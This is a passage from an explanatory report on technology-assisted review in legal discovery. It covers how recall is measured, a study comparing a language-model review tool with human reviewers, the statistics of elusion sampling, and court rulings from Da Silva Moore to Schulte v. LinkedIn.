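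I still accept the study's narrower claim that having someone read every document does not guarantee the best result. The Verizon overlaps, which Grossman and Cormack had no part in producing, suggest the same. Five searches by two expert teams are too few to support a general claim that TAR beats people.

Keeling and colleagues report from their own new data that human review combined with software can reach nearly 100% precision, especially with subject-matter experts, and that software is unreliable at picking out the key documents lawyers use at depositions and trial. The second finding matters more to the engineer, because a review can have high precision and high recall and still miss the decisive memo.

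### The Redgrave comparison

The June 2026 Redgrave study, in which an elusion test suggested 100% recall but an expert's blind review found 64%, also tested a language model. The firm's lawyers ran two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive of the drug maker Mallinckrodt's files. A document was relevant only if it bore on compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, so merely mentioning opioid sales was not enough.

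In the older process, Relativity's active learning tool ranked the documents, and a team of 24 first-pass reviewers read and labelled them. In the newer one, a lawyer wrote instructions for aiR, Relativity's language-model tool, and aiR labelled every document. A subject-matter expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the results of either process and marked 73 as relevant.

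| | Older process | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled documents selected | 120 | 224 |
| Of these, relevant according to the expert | 47 | 64 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 64.4% (52–75%) | 87.7% (78–94%) |
| Precision (95% interval) | 39.2% (30–48%) | 28.6% (23–35%) |
| Human working time | 1,123 hours | 18 hours |

The percentages and intervals are published figures, and the counts are calculated from them. The recall intervals don't overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap.

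In *Results Are In*, an article on Relativity's website, Keeling, a co-managing partner of Redgrave, argues that including more documents is often worth the extra reading when missing a document is the greater risk. He also reports that the expert looked again at 151 documents that the expert had marked as irrelevant and the language model had marked as relevant. With the model's reasons and citations in front of him, the expert changed ten of them to relevant.

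Keeling presents the ten changes as the tool helping an expert catch relevant documents he had missed. The legal technology analyst Neil Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, is less sure. If the changes were right, the expert whose labels were the standard for the whole study had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. If they were wrong, a fluent explanation had persuaded him to make them. No second expert checked the changes, so we can't tell whether they were right.

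Rereading only the disagreements also means that the tool's score can rise but not fall, because each disagreement already counted against it. The ten changes raise the language model's recall to 74 / 83, or 89%, and its precision to 33%. The expert could have found mistakes that would lower its score only by rereading documents on which he and the tool agreed.

### The human filter

Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the study, using data that Redgrave provided and helped them understand. Their main objection is that the two reviews did different jobs. The older process counted a document as found only if the software put it forward and a first-pass reviewer then accepted it, while the language model's selections didn't need a person's agreement.

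This matters because the reviewers and the expert often disagreed about relevance. The reviewers rejected 34% of the documents the expert called relevant, and he rejected 61% of the documents they accepted. Their overlap was 32%, which is fairly typical for professional reviewers. With these reviewers making the final decision, even perfect software could have reached only about 66% recall by the expert's standard, compared with the 64% that the older process reached.

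Cormack and Grossman then compared the tools on equal terms, with and without the human filter.

| | Older software | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall when reviewers have the final say | 64% | 59.5% |
| Recall when the software has the final say | 97.2% | 88% |

The first row is a serious problem for the main result. Keeling writes that documents flagged by the language model would then go to people for possible review. If those people had been the same 24 reviewers, they would again have rejected about a third of the relevant documents, and the advantage over the older process would have disappeared.

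The older software's result in the second row is weak evidence of its quality because it put forward 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, or 76% of the collection, and so was likely to include nearly everything relevant. The language model selected only about 22% of the sample. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that handing over everything the older tool put forward would probably be disproportionate. Their better argument is that the differences between the tools are within the margin of error when the tools are compared at the same number of documents.

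The reanalysis also shows that, of the 36 percentage points of recall the older process lost, only about three came from relevant documents that the software never put forward. The other 33 came from relevant documents that reviewers had read and rejected. The elusion test's 100% was therefore close to the truth for the discard pile, but nearly all the losses were outside it.

Redgrave's result has some strengths. A client who buys managed review gets the reviewers along with the software, so comparing the two services as a whole is reasonable. The difference in working time is huge. In the strict setting, which counts only documents the language model rated with fairly high confidence, the model had a 42% overlap with the expert, compared with 32% for the reviewers. Some of that lead may be chance, because there were only 73 relevant documents.

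Cormack and Grossman also trained S-CAL, their own sampling-based method, on 2,000 of the first-pass reviewers' labels. It did about as well as the language model and ran in eight seconds on ordinary hardware, after less than an hour of preparation. Labelling 2,000 documents takes about 40 hours at 50 an hour, compared with 18 hours of a lawyer's time for the language model, but first-pass reviewers are usually cheaper per hour than lawyers. Relativity did not disclose enough about its prices for Cormack and Grossman to compare total costs.

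S-CAL's overlap with the expert was 36%, slightly higher than that of the reviewers who had trained it. This is plausible, since software can't easily learn careless mistakes that follow no pattern, though it will learn a consistent misunderstanding.

Cormack and Grossman are less convincing on precision. Redgrave's lawyers partly blame the low precision on low prevalence, since only 7.3% of the documents were relevant. Cormack and Grossman reply that precision was much higher in the 2009 TREC tests, even though only 0.3% to 1.5% of the documents were relevant. But the Waterloo team had read every document it handed over, so those searches had a human filter, which is what Cormack and Grossman say made the Redgrave comparison unfair.

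The study covers one matter, one team of reviewers and one set of instructions, which Redgrave has kept confidential. The documents were a small, non-random part of a collection of 1.4 million. Cormack and Grossman add that the results may not carry over to an obscure dispute because the opioid litigation was so widely reported. Presumably, a language model's training data already includes a lot about that litigation.

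### How labels distort an elusion sample

Reviewers who disagree with the expert when they read selected documents will also disagree with him when they read an elusion sample. The effect there is easy to calculate. Suppose M relevant documents remain among N unread ones, and people read a random sample of n. If they recognise a relevant document with probability s, called their sensitivity, they will find on average

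n × (M / N) × s

relevant documents. The sample therefore tells the lawyers about s × M, the misses these reviewers would recognise. Dividing by s, as in the earlier example with 75%, turns a bound on these into a bound on M.

The engineer's former employer had found 8,000 relevant documents, and its one-sided upper bound on the number missed was 3,550. If its reviewers catch only half of the relevant documents in the sample, that bound doubles to 7,100.

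| Sensitivity of the reviewers | Corrected bound on misses | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,550 | 69% |
| 75% | 4,730 | 63% |
| 66% (as in the Redgrave study) | 5,380 | 60% |
| 50% | 7,100 | 53% |
| 25% | 14,200 | 36% |

A larger sample can make up for low sensitivity. Reviewers with 50% sensitivity would have to read about 6,000 documents and find no relevant ones to get the same bound that a perfect reviewer would get by finding none in 3,000.

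Estimating s is harder. It may well be lower in the elusion sample than in the rest of the review, because reviewers expect to find few relevant documents in the discard pile and may start to skim after several hundred irrelevant ones in a row. If a dull email mentions the "reorganisation we discussed", a reviewer might open the attachment when the email comes from the top of the ranking but skip it when the email comes from the bottom.

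The reviewers may also have taught the software their mistakes. Suppose they wrongly believe the request doesn't cover messages about the engineer's replacement. They reject the first few such messages, and the software learns to rank the rest low. Some of those messages then turn up in the elusion sample, and the same reviewers reject them again. Their sensitivity could be 90% for relevant documents in general but close to zero for those in the discard pile.

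The lawyers could test their reviewers by slipping 60 known relevant documents into the sample. If the reviewers recognise 45, their sensitivity on those documents is about 75%. But the search found these documents, so they are probably easier to recognise than the ones it missed. Relevant documents found in another way, such as through a witness, would make a better test.

Mistakes in the other direction can be even larger. Suppose that 6 of the 3,000 documents in the sample are relevant and the reviewers recognise all of them, but they also wrongly accept 1% of the irrelevant ones. They will mark about 36 documents as relevant, and the company will estimate that it missed 10,800 instead of 1,800. Estimated recall falls from 82% to 43%. If f is the share of irrelevant documents that reviewers wrongly accept and q is the share of the sample that they mark as relevant, the true elusion rate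 is

(q − f) / (s − f).

The formula is correct but of little practical use when relevant documents are rare, because nobody knows a review team's error rate, f, precisely enough. With q at 1.2% and s at 100%, the formula gives about 1,800 misses if f is 1%, but about 2,700 if f is 0.9% and 900 if f is 1.1%.

### What blind review and adjudication repair

Having a senior lawyer reread the 36 accepted documents is much easier. This removes the false alarms but can't recover relevant documents that the reviewers rejected, so if the company stops there, it corrects only the mistakes that made its search look worse than it was.

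Blind review deals with the effect of expectations, because the reader can't tell which documents come from the discard pile. The reader should also be someone who didn't train the software, so that the same misunderstanding doesn't affect both the search and the test.

A blind sample of the whole collection has another advantage. If the reader recognises the same share s of the relevant documents everywhere, the estimate becomes

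recall = sF / (sF + sM) = F / (F + M),

and the reader's sensitivity cancels out. With an elusion sample, it doesn't, because F comes from the first-pass reviewers and only M depends on the new reader. The cancellation fails if missed documents are harder to recognise than found ones, which they often will be. In that case, the blind estimate of recall is still too high.

False alarms don't cancel out in the recall estimate. The three-part sample in the previous section gave an estimate of 66%. If the blind reader had also wrongly marked one in 200 irrelevant documents as relevant, the estimate would have been about 46%, because most of those false alarms would have come from the huge unread group. Blinding doesn't prevent such errors or clarify a vague request.

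Adjudication can remove many of the remaining mistakes. Two people read each document, and a third decides the ones they disagree about. If each of the first two misses 34% of the relevant documents and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 12% will be missed by both. Their mistakes are usually related, since a document with an obscure code name is hard for everybody, so the true figure will be between 12% and 34%. The third person never sees the documents that both missed. A random sample of the documents that both rejected would reveal some of them, but relevant documents are rare there too, so the sample would have to be large.

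The adjudicator should not know who gave which label or see only one side's arguments. Cameron would like to see an experiment in which an expert reads a language model's reasons and can change his mind in either direction. A second, independent expert, with the final say, would decide whether the model had corrected the first or merely persuaded him.

Even a careful procedure like this leaves the final decision to someone who might decide differently next month, as the archivist did. Such changes affect comparisons between searches less than they affect recall figures. In the Verizon sample, Team B had higher recall and lower precision than Team A under both standards, although Team A's recall changed by 28 percentage points between them. When two searches did the same task, evaluators can therefore often tell which found more relevant documents with much more confidence than they can tell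 whether either reached 75% recall.

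## How courts came to accept TAR

American courts began accepting TAR in 2012, with a discrimination case in New York. Their standard was roughly that a judge could let a company use TAR without knowing what recall it would reach, as long as no other search method looked better.

### The dispute in Da Silva Moore

On February 24, 2012, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck issued what appears to be the first court ruling to approve TAR, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe & MSL Group*. Peck was handling discovery on behalf of the district judge. Five women had sued Publicis Groupe, one of the world's four largest advertising companies, and its American public relations subsidiary, MSL. They claimed that MSL paid women less than men, passed them over for promotion and pushed them out during a reorganisation. The evidence was among about three million emails.

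The decision probably surprised neither side, because Peck had published an article four months earlier urging lawyers to use TAR and had reminded both sides of it at their first discovery conference. The plaintiffs later tried to have him removed from the case, but the district judge, Andrew Carter, refused and found no bias in the decision on TAR, according to a note on *Da Silva Moore* by the law firm K&L Gates.

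Peck stressed that he had not ordered anyone to use TAR. In his account, the plaintiffs accepted it in principle and objected to how MSL planned to use it. But they recorded an objection to the entire search protocol when they submitted it jointly with MSL, and they later told Carter that they had never agreed to TAR.

The parties also disagreed about how many emails to review. MSL wanted to train the software and then read and hand over only the 40,000 top-ranked emails, at an expected cost of $200,000, or $5 each. Peck called this a "pig in a poke" because nobody knew yet how many relevant emails would rank below the top 40,000, and he refused to set a cutoff based on cost alone.

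The protocol he approved worked like this:

1. MSL's lawyers label a random sample of 2,399 emails from the whole collection.
2. They add emails found through keyword searches, including 4,000 from the plaintiffs' own keywords, and others chosen by judgment. Together these form the seed set.
3. The software suggests more emails. The lawyers read at least 500 of them, correct the labels, and the software retrains. They do this seven times, or fewer if the number of emails predicted to be relevant changes by less than 5% and no new highly relevant ones appear.
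4. The lawyers read a random sample of 2,399 emails from those the software excluded.
5. They read every email the software predicts to be relevant, and hand over the ones that are relevant and not privileged.

MSL also agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged email its lawyers read in the first four steps, including the irrelevant ones, and the labels the lawyers gave them. This let the plaintiffs challenge the lawyers' judgments as well as the software. They had five days to object if the closing sample worried them, and MSL did not have to start the final reading until the parties or the court had resolved the objection.

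The samples were less informative than their size suggests. The lawyers chose a sample size of 2,399 to get a margin of error of two percentage points. For three million emails, that margin is 60,000 emails, more than MSL had originally wanted to read. Even if the closing sample contained no relevant emails, MSL could still have missed about 3,700. The lawyers were also to draw this sample before reading the selected emails, so they would not yet know how many relevant ones the search had found.

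Any recall figure would also have covered only the emails MSL collected. Peck left out the mailboxes of seven male colleagues whose duties the plaintiffs wanted to compare with their own. He thought the plaintiffs could get that information by questioning the men under oath.

### What Peck decided and what he postponed

The plaintiffs argued that TAR gave MSL's lawyers unlawful cover, because Rule 26(g) required them to certify that their production was "complete". Peck replied that this requirement applies only to initial disclosures, in which each side lists the witnesses and documents it may use to support its own case. When responding to a document request, lawyers certify only that they made a reasonable inquiry and that the response is consistent with the rules, including proportionality. He added that no lawyer could honestly certify that a production from three million emails was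 complete, whatever the search method.

They also wanted him to test MSL's method under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and *Daubert*, the Supreme Court decision that requires judges to screen expert testimony for reliability. Peck held that neither applies to searches in discovery, because both govern what experts may tell a jury and nobody was going to offer the search itself as evidence. Each email would have to qualify as evidence on its own, however MSL had found it. On this view, a judge can approve TAR without first finding the software scientifically reliable.

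Their best objection was that the protocol set no limit on how many relevant emails the closing sample could contain. Without one, they said, the court was "kicking the can down the road". Peck agreed that he was postponing the question but thought he had to. He first wanted to know how many relevant emails the search would find, what it would cost, and whether the case would become a class action. He also wanted to see what any missed emails were about. Missing one highly relevant email might mean retraining the software, while missing several that added nothing new might not matter.

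Peck was right that a fixed number would have been arbitrary. Suppose the plaintiffs had asked for 75% recall. If MSL found 30,000 relevant emails, it could miss 10,000, and about eight of those would appear in the closing sample. If it found only 3,000, it could miss 1,000, and the expected number in the sample would be less than one. But the parties could have agreed on the 75% in advance and worked out the permitted number later. Because Peck left the target open too, they were likely to argue about the standard once each side knew which answer suited it.

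He gave five reasons for approving TAR:

- the parties' agreement
- the volume of emails
- the superiority of TAR to the available alternatives
- the need for a cost-effective and proportionate search
- MSL's openness about its process

The comparison with the alternatives would matter most if the requesting party opposed TAR altogether. Peck would ask such a party what it suggested instead. Reading three million emails was too expensive. Keyword searching often meant guessing words the other side might have used, and it also returned too many documents. The word "training" alone had 165,208 hits in MSL's emails. He cited Blair and Maron's finding of 20% recall as evidence that keyword searches also miss many relevant documents.

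Peck relied on Roitblat and colleagues and on Grossman and Cormack's 2011 study for the claim that software is at least as accurate as people, but both are weaker evidence than he suggested. The 2011 study does fit this protocol, because MSL's lawyers were going to read every email the software selected, as the Waterloo team had. Peck did not need to show that TAR was better than reading everything, because nobody proposed to pay for a full review.

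Comparing TAR with keyword search can justify choosing TAR, but it can't show that the result is good enough. If keywords would find 40% of the relevant emails and TAR would find 60%, MSL should use TAR, but the plaintiffs would still be missing 40% of the relevant emails.

Peck held only that TAR is "an acceptable way to search for relevant ESI in appropriate cases", where ESI means electronically stored information. He added that parties did not have to use it in every case, that this protocol might not suit other cases, and that he was not endorsing any product. He could make no finding about recall because MSL had not finished the search.

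### The district judge's review

Carter upheld the ruling in April 2012. K&L Gates's *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* reports that he applied a very deferential standard, asking only whether Peck's conclusion was clearly erroneous or contrary to law. He called the objections about reliability premature. He said the plaintiffs could return to court if the method failed or the sample proved too small, and that the court would not keep relevant information from them.

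CCB Journal quotes Carter as finding it "difficult to ascertain" that the software was less reliable than keyword search. In practice, this puts the burden of proof on the objector rather than on the party using TAR. The plaintiffs could have stopped MSL from using TAR only with evidence that it was worse than keyword search, and they could hardly have had such evidence before the search began.

It is unclear whether anyone ever tested the result, so the most famous approval of TAR may never have produced a recall figure. ComplexDiscovery, a publisher that covers e-discovery, compiled an index of the main filings up to October 2013. It lists the plaintiffs' failed attempts to get higher courts to intervene and a May 2012 order in which Peck stopped MSL's production of electronic documents, but none of the filings' titles mentions the closing sample.

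### Keywords first, in Biomet

The *Biomet* litigation over hip implants raised a question that Peck had not faced. The manufacturer had run a keyword search before using TAR, and the plaintiffs said this had tainted everything after it. Judge Robert Miller of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana ruled on the dispute in April 2013 in his *Order Regarding Discovery of ESI*.

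Biomet had used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million, then removed duplicates, which left 2.5 million for TAR. The plaintiffs wanted Biomet to start again and run TAR on all 19.5 million, with lawyers from both sides training the software together. Biomet had already spent about $1.07 million and expected to spend between $2 million and $3.25 million in total. Starting again would have cost it another low seven-figure sum.

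Miller asked whether Biomet had met its obligations and whether the extra search was worth the cost, not whether TAR alone would have been a better method. He accepted that the search might turn up more relevant documents, but he couldn't conclude that the likely benefit would equal or outweigh the burden, even with hundreds of plaintiffs and a very large sum in dispute. If the plaintiffs still wanted the search, they would have to pay for it.

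The order's weakness is its treatment of the numbers. Biomet's sampling suggested that 0.55% to 1.33% of the documents the keywords left out were relevant, compared with 1.37% to 2.47% of the whole collection. At the midpoints of those ranges, the keywords had left out about 147,000 of 374,000 relevant documents, duplicates included, which is the loss of about 40% that Grossman and Cormack pointed out.

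The law firm Morgan Lewis (2013) criticised the court for accepting measurements of precision instead of recall. The sampling figures were actually elusion and prevalence, and the court could have used them to estimate the keyword filter's recall, but it did not.

The plaintiffs weakened their own case by relying on a law journal article for the claim that TAR finds 75% of relevant documents and keywords only 20%. The court found that the 75% was a target that the defendants in another case had proposed. The plaintiffs also cited studies in which Boolean searches, which combine words with operators such as "and" and "or", found less than a quarter of the relevant documents. Miller replied that nothing in the record showed that modern keyword searches were equivalent to those searches. The distinction is thin, since he acknowledged in the same passage that keyword searching is based on Boolean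 language.

His decision to refuse a new search may still have been right. The search would have cost $3 million, or about $20 for each missing document even if it found all of them, and many would have been duplicates or added nothing. But that would justify refusing the search because the missing documents were not worth the money, not because there were few of them.

Biomet had offered to add search terms suggested by the plaintiffs, and to hand over the rest of the non-privileged documents among the 2.5 million so that the plaintiffs could check its selection. The plaintiffs turned down both offers. They said they didn't know Biomet's internal vocabulary well enough to suggest terms. The second offer would not have covered the documents that the keyword search had excluded.

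### Settled practice by 2015

Three years after his first ruling, Peck (2015) wrote in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.* that it was "black letter law", meaning settled beyond serious dispute, that courts will let a producing party use TAR if it wants to. He cited nine other decisions, all from trial courts rather than appeal courts. At least two were orders the parties had agreed to, as was the order in *Rio Tinto*. The law was settled in the sense that trial judges kept reaching the same result.

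One of the nine was *Dynamo Holdings*, a 2014 case in which the tax authorities opposed TAR as "unproven technology". The Tax Court disagreed. It also said courts do not normally tell a party how to review its documents, any more than they would decide whether a paralegal or a senior lawyer should read a box of paper. The authorities could file another motion if they later had grounds to believe the response was incomplete.

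An earlier agreement could still prevent a party from using TAR. In *Progressive v. Delaney*, also from 2014, the parties had agreed that people would read every document that matched the keywords. Progressive, an insurer, later wanted to use TAR on those documents instead. The judge thought TAR was far more accurate but held Progressive to its agreement. In *Bridgestone v. IBM*, another judge allowed a similar change partway through discovery.

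In *Rio Tinto*, Peck also wrote that courts should not hold TAR to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review. Otherwise, parties would avoid it for fear of spending more on court fights than they saved on reading documents.

It would be odd to demand proof of recall from a company that uses TAR and nothing from one that picks ten keywords. But courts could also treat the methods equally by demanding more from keyword searches. The agreed protocol in *Rio Tinto* moved in that direction. A side that used keywords to shrink the collection before TAR had to read a random sample of the removed documents and tell the other side how many it had removed.

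The protocol also required a random sample of the documents that TAR rejected. The producing party had to disclose the sample size, the number of relevant documents in the sample and the recall estimated from it, but did not have to reach any particular recall. Rio Tinto's lawyers told the court they would stop once the share of relevant documents in the sample was "within the margin of error". If they meant the protocol's margin of two percentage points, a million rejected documents could include 20,000 relevant ones and still pass. Peck had told the parties that their protocol was somewhat vague.

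He left open whether the producing party must show the other side its training documents, because Rio Tinto and Vale had already agreed to share theirs. He noted that the requesting party can check a search in other ways, such as an estimate of recall at the end, samples of the rejected documents, and gaps in the documents it receives.

### Ireland, England and Australia

The Irish High Court approved TAR in 2015 in *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v. Quinn*, although the defendants opposed it. The Irish Court of Appeal upheld the decision, as Peck (2016) noted in *Hyles v. City of New York*.

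England followed in February 2016. In *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd*, Matthews (2016) had to decide how a company should search back-up tapes for evidence that its former directors had misused tens of millions of pounds. The tapes contained 17.6 million files, or about 3.1 million without duplicates. The parties had agreed to use TAR but wanted the court's approval because no English judge had ruled on it.

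The English rules also require a reasonable search and list considerations similar to those in Rule 26, such as the number of documents and the expense of finding them. Matthews found nothing in them that dealt in detail with this kind of software. Under one practice direction, "automated methods of searching" may be reasonable when people can't reasonably read everything, but will often be insufficient on their own. He relied partly on *Da Silva Moore* and, according to *For the First Time, English Court Approves Use of Predictive Coding* (2016), saw "no factors of any weight pointing in the opposite direction".

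English parties also have fewer documents to find. Oard and Webber explain that they must disclose the documents they rely on and those that help or harm either side's case, whereas American parties must hand over everything relevant to the request. A search could therefore be adequate in England but miss many documents that an American court would expect.

The Supreme Court of Victoria accepted TAR the same year in *McConnell Dowell v. Santam*.

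### A party may refuse to use it

By August 2016, Peck thought that TAR was the best search tool for most cases. Pauline Hyles, who worked in New York City's finance department, asked him to make the City use it. She claimed that the City had discriminated against her by demoting her, cutting her salary and replacing her with a white man. The City preferred keywords because it was worried about cost and doubted that the two sides could cooperate on a seed set when they had argued so much about everything else.

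Peck agreed with Hyles that TAR is generally cheaper and better than keyword search, and said he would have liked the City to use it. He still refused to order it, relying on a principle from the Sedona Conference, a legal research group whose guidelines American judges often cite, that the party with the documents is best placed to choose how to search them. The City only had to get reasonable and proportionate results, even if a better tool was available.

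Earlier refusals had left some doubt about this. In *Biomet* and *Kleen Products*, where the plaintiffs had also asked for TAR, the defendants had already spent more than $1 million on their own searches. The City had spent little or nothing, so Peck could not rely on wasted money as a reason. In 2012, however, a Delaware judge had told both sides in a case about the Hooters restaurant chain to use TAR or explain why not, though neither had asked for it. He later let one side opt out because it had few documents.

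The English commentator Chris Dale thought an English court would have given Hyles the order she wanted. Peck said that TAR might one day be so common that refusing to use it would be unreasonable, but that "we are not there yet".

The same principle therefore protected both MSL's choice of TAR in 2012 and the City's choice of keywords. In both cases, the court let the producing party choose and told the other side to come back if the search failed. But the plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* were going to see a random sample of the emails that the software had rejected. Hyles had no such arrangement, and the order did not require the City to sample anything its keywords had left out. To make the City search again, she would have to show that its search was inadequate.

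## What recall courts and parties have asked for, and who may see the evidence

No federal rule sets a recall target, and Ahmadia and colleagues list rulings on validation that don't set one either. A 2024 ruling in the passengers' litigation against Uber required disclosure of recall and prevalence but set no percentage for either. The same year, the court in the social media addiction litigation told each side to take reasonable steps to validate its review and left the sides to work out what those steps were.

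The discovery lawyer Kelly Twigger writes in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* that recall of 70% to 80% has generally been considered defensible.

### Where the customary figure comes from

The custom seems to have grown out of numbers that parties proposed or agreed to. In *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, a 2012 Virginia case, the defendants proposed a recall target of 75% before they had run the search. In 2016, the parties in the *Bair Hugger* litigation over a patient-warming device put a target of 80% in their protocol, and the court approved it.

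The TAR guidelines that Duke's law school published in 2019 suggest that recall of 75% to 85% is appropriate in many cases. The next year, a judge in Kansas who was assessing a recall figure cited those guidelines, the *Bair Hugger* protocol and The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer* (2017), a survey of rulings, to show that courts had found 75% appropriate. This is a little circular, since courts approved figures that parties had agreed to, and parties then cited those approvals. The agreements show how much loss the parties would accept, but not whether the missing quarter of the relevant documents mattered.

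She also cited a 2017 pocket guide for judges from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. The guide warns that 80% recall may suit one review without being a benchmark for all others.

A much higher figure, 95%, appears in *Dynamo Holdings*, the case in which the tax authorities had objected to TAR. It was the software's recall setting, which determined where the cutoff went. People sometimes quote it as though someone had checked afterwards and confirmed that the search found 95% of the relevant documents. In 2016, after the search, the tax authorities complained that the response was incomplete. The Tax Court replied that its rules did not require a perfect search.

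### The price of going further in Lawson

Judge Angel Mitchell's ruling in *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, describes in unusual detail how two sides bargained over recall. Larry Lawson, the former chief executive of the aviation company Spirit, was suing it for retirement pay, with about $50 million at stake. Spirit had stopped paying because it believed his consulting work involving another company, Arconic, broke a promise not to compete. Lawson wanted documents showing how far the two companies' businesses overlapped.

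The parties first searched with keywords. Mitchell told them to aim for terms with an estimated "responsive hit rate" of at least 85%, which is a target for precision, not recall. Lawson's terms included "nut" and "procure*", and on average 5.1% of the documents they matched were relevant. By September 2019 both sides had given up on improving the terms, and Spirit agreed to run a continuous active learning tool on the 322,000 documents they had matched.

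Nobody had discussed recall. Two months later, Spirit announced that it would stop at 65% recall. Lawson said that 75% to 85% was more typical, and Spirit eventually accepted 80% to avoid another motion. It finally reported 85%. By then, its first-pass reviewers had marked about 800 more documents as relevant, but its law firm had not given those documents the second reading that the parties had agreed on. Lawson asked the court to make Spirit hand them over.

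Mitchell refused. Spirit had already spent about $600,000 to produce fewer than 10,000 relevant documents, and it estimated that finishing the rest would cost $30,000 to $40,000. She noted that Lawson called the documents "critical" but wouldn't pay for them, that he already had many documents on the same question, and that some of the 800 might prove irrelevant on the second reading.

The judge's cost argument is weaker than it seems, because the last 800 documents would have cost less per document than the earlier ones. They would have cost $40,000, or $50 each, while Spirit had paid about $66 for each of the 9,128 relevant documents it had produced or withheld as privileged. She also wrote that Lawson was effectively demanding 100% recall, but the documents he wanted would have raised Spirit's own estimate of recall only to about 93%. The better reason for her decision is that more documents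 about the same overlap were unlikely to change anything. Lawson had $50 million at stake and would probably have paid the $40,000 if he had expected them to.

He persisted, and the court later made him pay Spirit's TAR costs, according to the Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023). Ahmadia and colleagues put the total cost of Spirit's review at $791,700, or about $2.45 per document in the collection.

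The 85% recall figure is a point estimate, and the ruling gives no confidence interval. Spirit said that 3.3% of the 322,000 documents were relevant, or about 10,600, and it had accounted for 9,128 of them. If the 3.3% came from a random sample of 2,400 documents, for example, true recall could have been as low as 69%. The 85% also covers only documents that matched Lawson's keywords in the files of ten employees, so recall for everything Spirit held was probably lower.

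| Case | Figure | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| *Global Aerospace* (2012) | 75% | Target the defendants proposed |
| *Bair Hugger* (2016) | 80% | Target in an agreed protocol |
| *Dynamo Holdings* (2016) | 95% | Setting for the software |
| *Lawson* (2020) | 65% | Point at which Spirit planned to stop |
| *Lawson* (2020) | 80% | Target Spirit accepted |
| *Lawson* (2020) | 85% | Point estimate of the result |

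None of these figures is a confidence bound, and the difference can be large. By the calculation behind Lewis and colleagues' stopping rule, a recall estimate of 85% from a random sample with about 158 relevant documents supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that recall is at least 80%. At Spirit's prevalence, people would have to label about 4,800 documents to find that many relevant ones.

### Discovery on discovery

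Unlike Lawson, who knew that the 800 documents existed, the engineer suing her former employer has received 8,000 relevant documents and doesn't know how many are missing. Her simplest option is to ask for the company's elusion sample. Courts call such a request "discovery on discovery", because it concerns how the other side searched rather than what happened between the parties. They usually refuse it unless the person asking can point to a specific deficiency in what the other side handed over.

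The best evidence of a deficiency is in the unreviewed set, which the engineer can't see, so she has to look for gaps in what she received. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* recommends comparing the documents with other sources and checking for missing people and broken email threads. These checks can catch scattered losses, but they are much less likely to reveal that the software missed a whole category of documents, which is the failure that would hurt her most. For example, if the software ranked every email with a code name low, the replies would be missing along with the original messages, so the threads wouldn't look broken.

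Courts follow the rule partly to limit costs. If each side could inspect the other's search whenever it was suspicious, many lawsuits would involve a second dispute over how the documents were found. Another reason is that requests to inspect a search rarely bear on who should win the case.

Privilege is another concern, because a lawyer's instructions to reviewers can reveal what the lawyer thinks the case is about. American law protects such preparatory material as "work product". Sharing a sample of rejected documents also gives the other side papers it had no right to, since they are irrelevant according to the producing party.

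Judges also rely on the lawyer's certificate under Rule 26(g), and on the principle from *Hyles* that the party with the documents knows best how to search them. But a certificate deters carelessness only if someone might discover it, and the rule makes that less likely. A certificate also doesn't help when an honest lawyer doesn't know that the software missed relevant documents.

A party's duty to measure its search is separate from any duty to show anyone the result. According to The Sedona Conference, some courts, including the one in the *Diisocyanates* antitrust litigation, have held that a reasonable inquiry with TAR includes validating the result. The special master in *Diisocyanates* later considered the recall of the keywords and TAR together. A California judge had been less demanding in 2014, telling a party that wanted the City of Los Angeles to validate its search to share the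 cost.

Judges have also ordered samples without first requiring proof that a search missed relevant documents. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), the drug company had searched with keywords and refused to check what the search missed. The judge ordered it to take a random sample of the documents that did not match and hand over any relevant ones. He saw no reason to require such a sample after TAR but not after a keyword search. On his reasoning, the sample is an ordinary part of searching, so the other side doesn't have to justify asking for it.

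More often, the producing party has lost the court's trust. In the *Valsartan* litigation, a drug maker had agreed to disclose any use of TAR promptly but raised it more than a year later. It refused to let the plaintiffs see 5,000 documents the software had rejected, said it would abandon TAR, and used it anyway. The court gave the plaintiffs the right to review those 5,000 documents.

### Schulte v. LinkedIn

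In 2026, a federal court in California applied the rule to a language model. LinkedIn's paying subscribers had accused the company of monopolising professional social networking. LinkedIn planned to have Relativity's aiR label the 204,444 documents left after running 25 search strings on the files of 19 people. When the plaintiffs asked for details, LinkedIn said that it had used no training set, that aiR would make the final decisions about relevance, and that people would check samples from each category of label.

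The plaintiffs did not object to a language model making those decisions. They asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to order LinkedIn not to filter with keywords first, to run aiR on all the files, and to disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the model's work. She denied all three requests in an order she signed on June 30.

Her decision on keywords followed *Biomet*. Two of the 19 people had about 800 gigabytes of files between them, so running aiR on everything would have been expensive. The plaintiffs also had not shown that any of the 25 strings was too narrow. She told the parties to discuss the strings within 21 days and let the plaintiffs return to court if the parties couldn't agree.

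Other courts have been less willing to allow keyword filters. In the 2022 *Allergan* litigation over breast implants, the judge refused to let the defendants use keywords before TAR, partly because they had not shown that searching everything would be a burden. In *Schulte*, by contrast, the plaintiffs had to show that the filter was bad.

eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes at length Beeler's two reasons for refusing the figures. First, the parties' existing order required each side to say whether it would use TAR to filter out irrelevant documents. She treated aiR as "a form of Technology Assisted Review", so LinkedIn had met that requirement by disclosing it. Second, the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency. They pointed only to the size of the collection, and she held that 204,444 documents did not by themselves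 suggest a problem.

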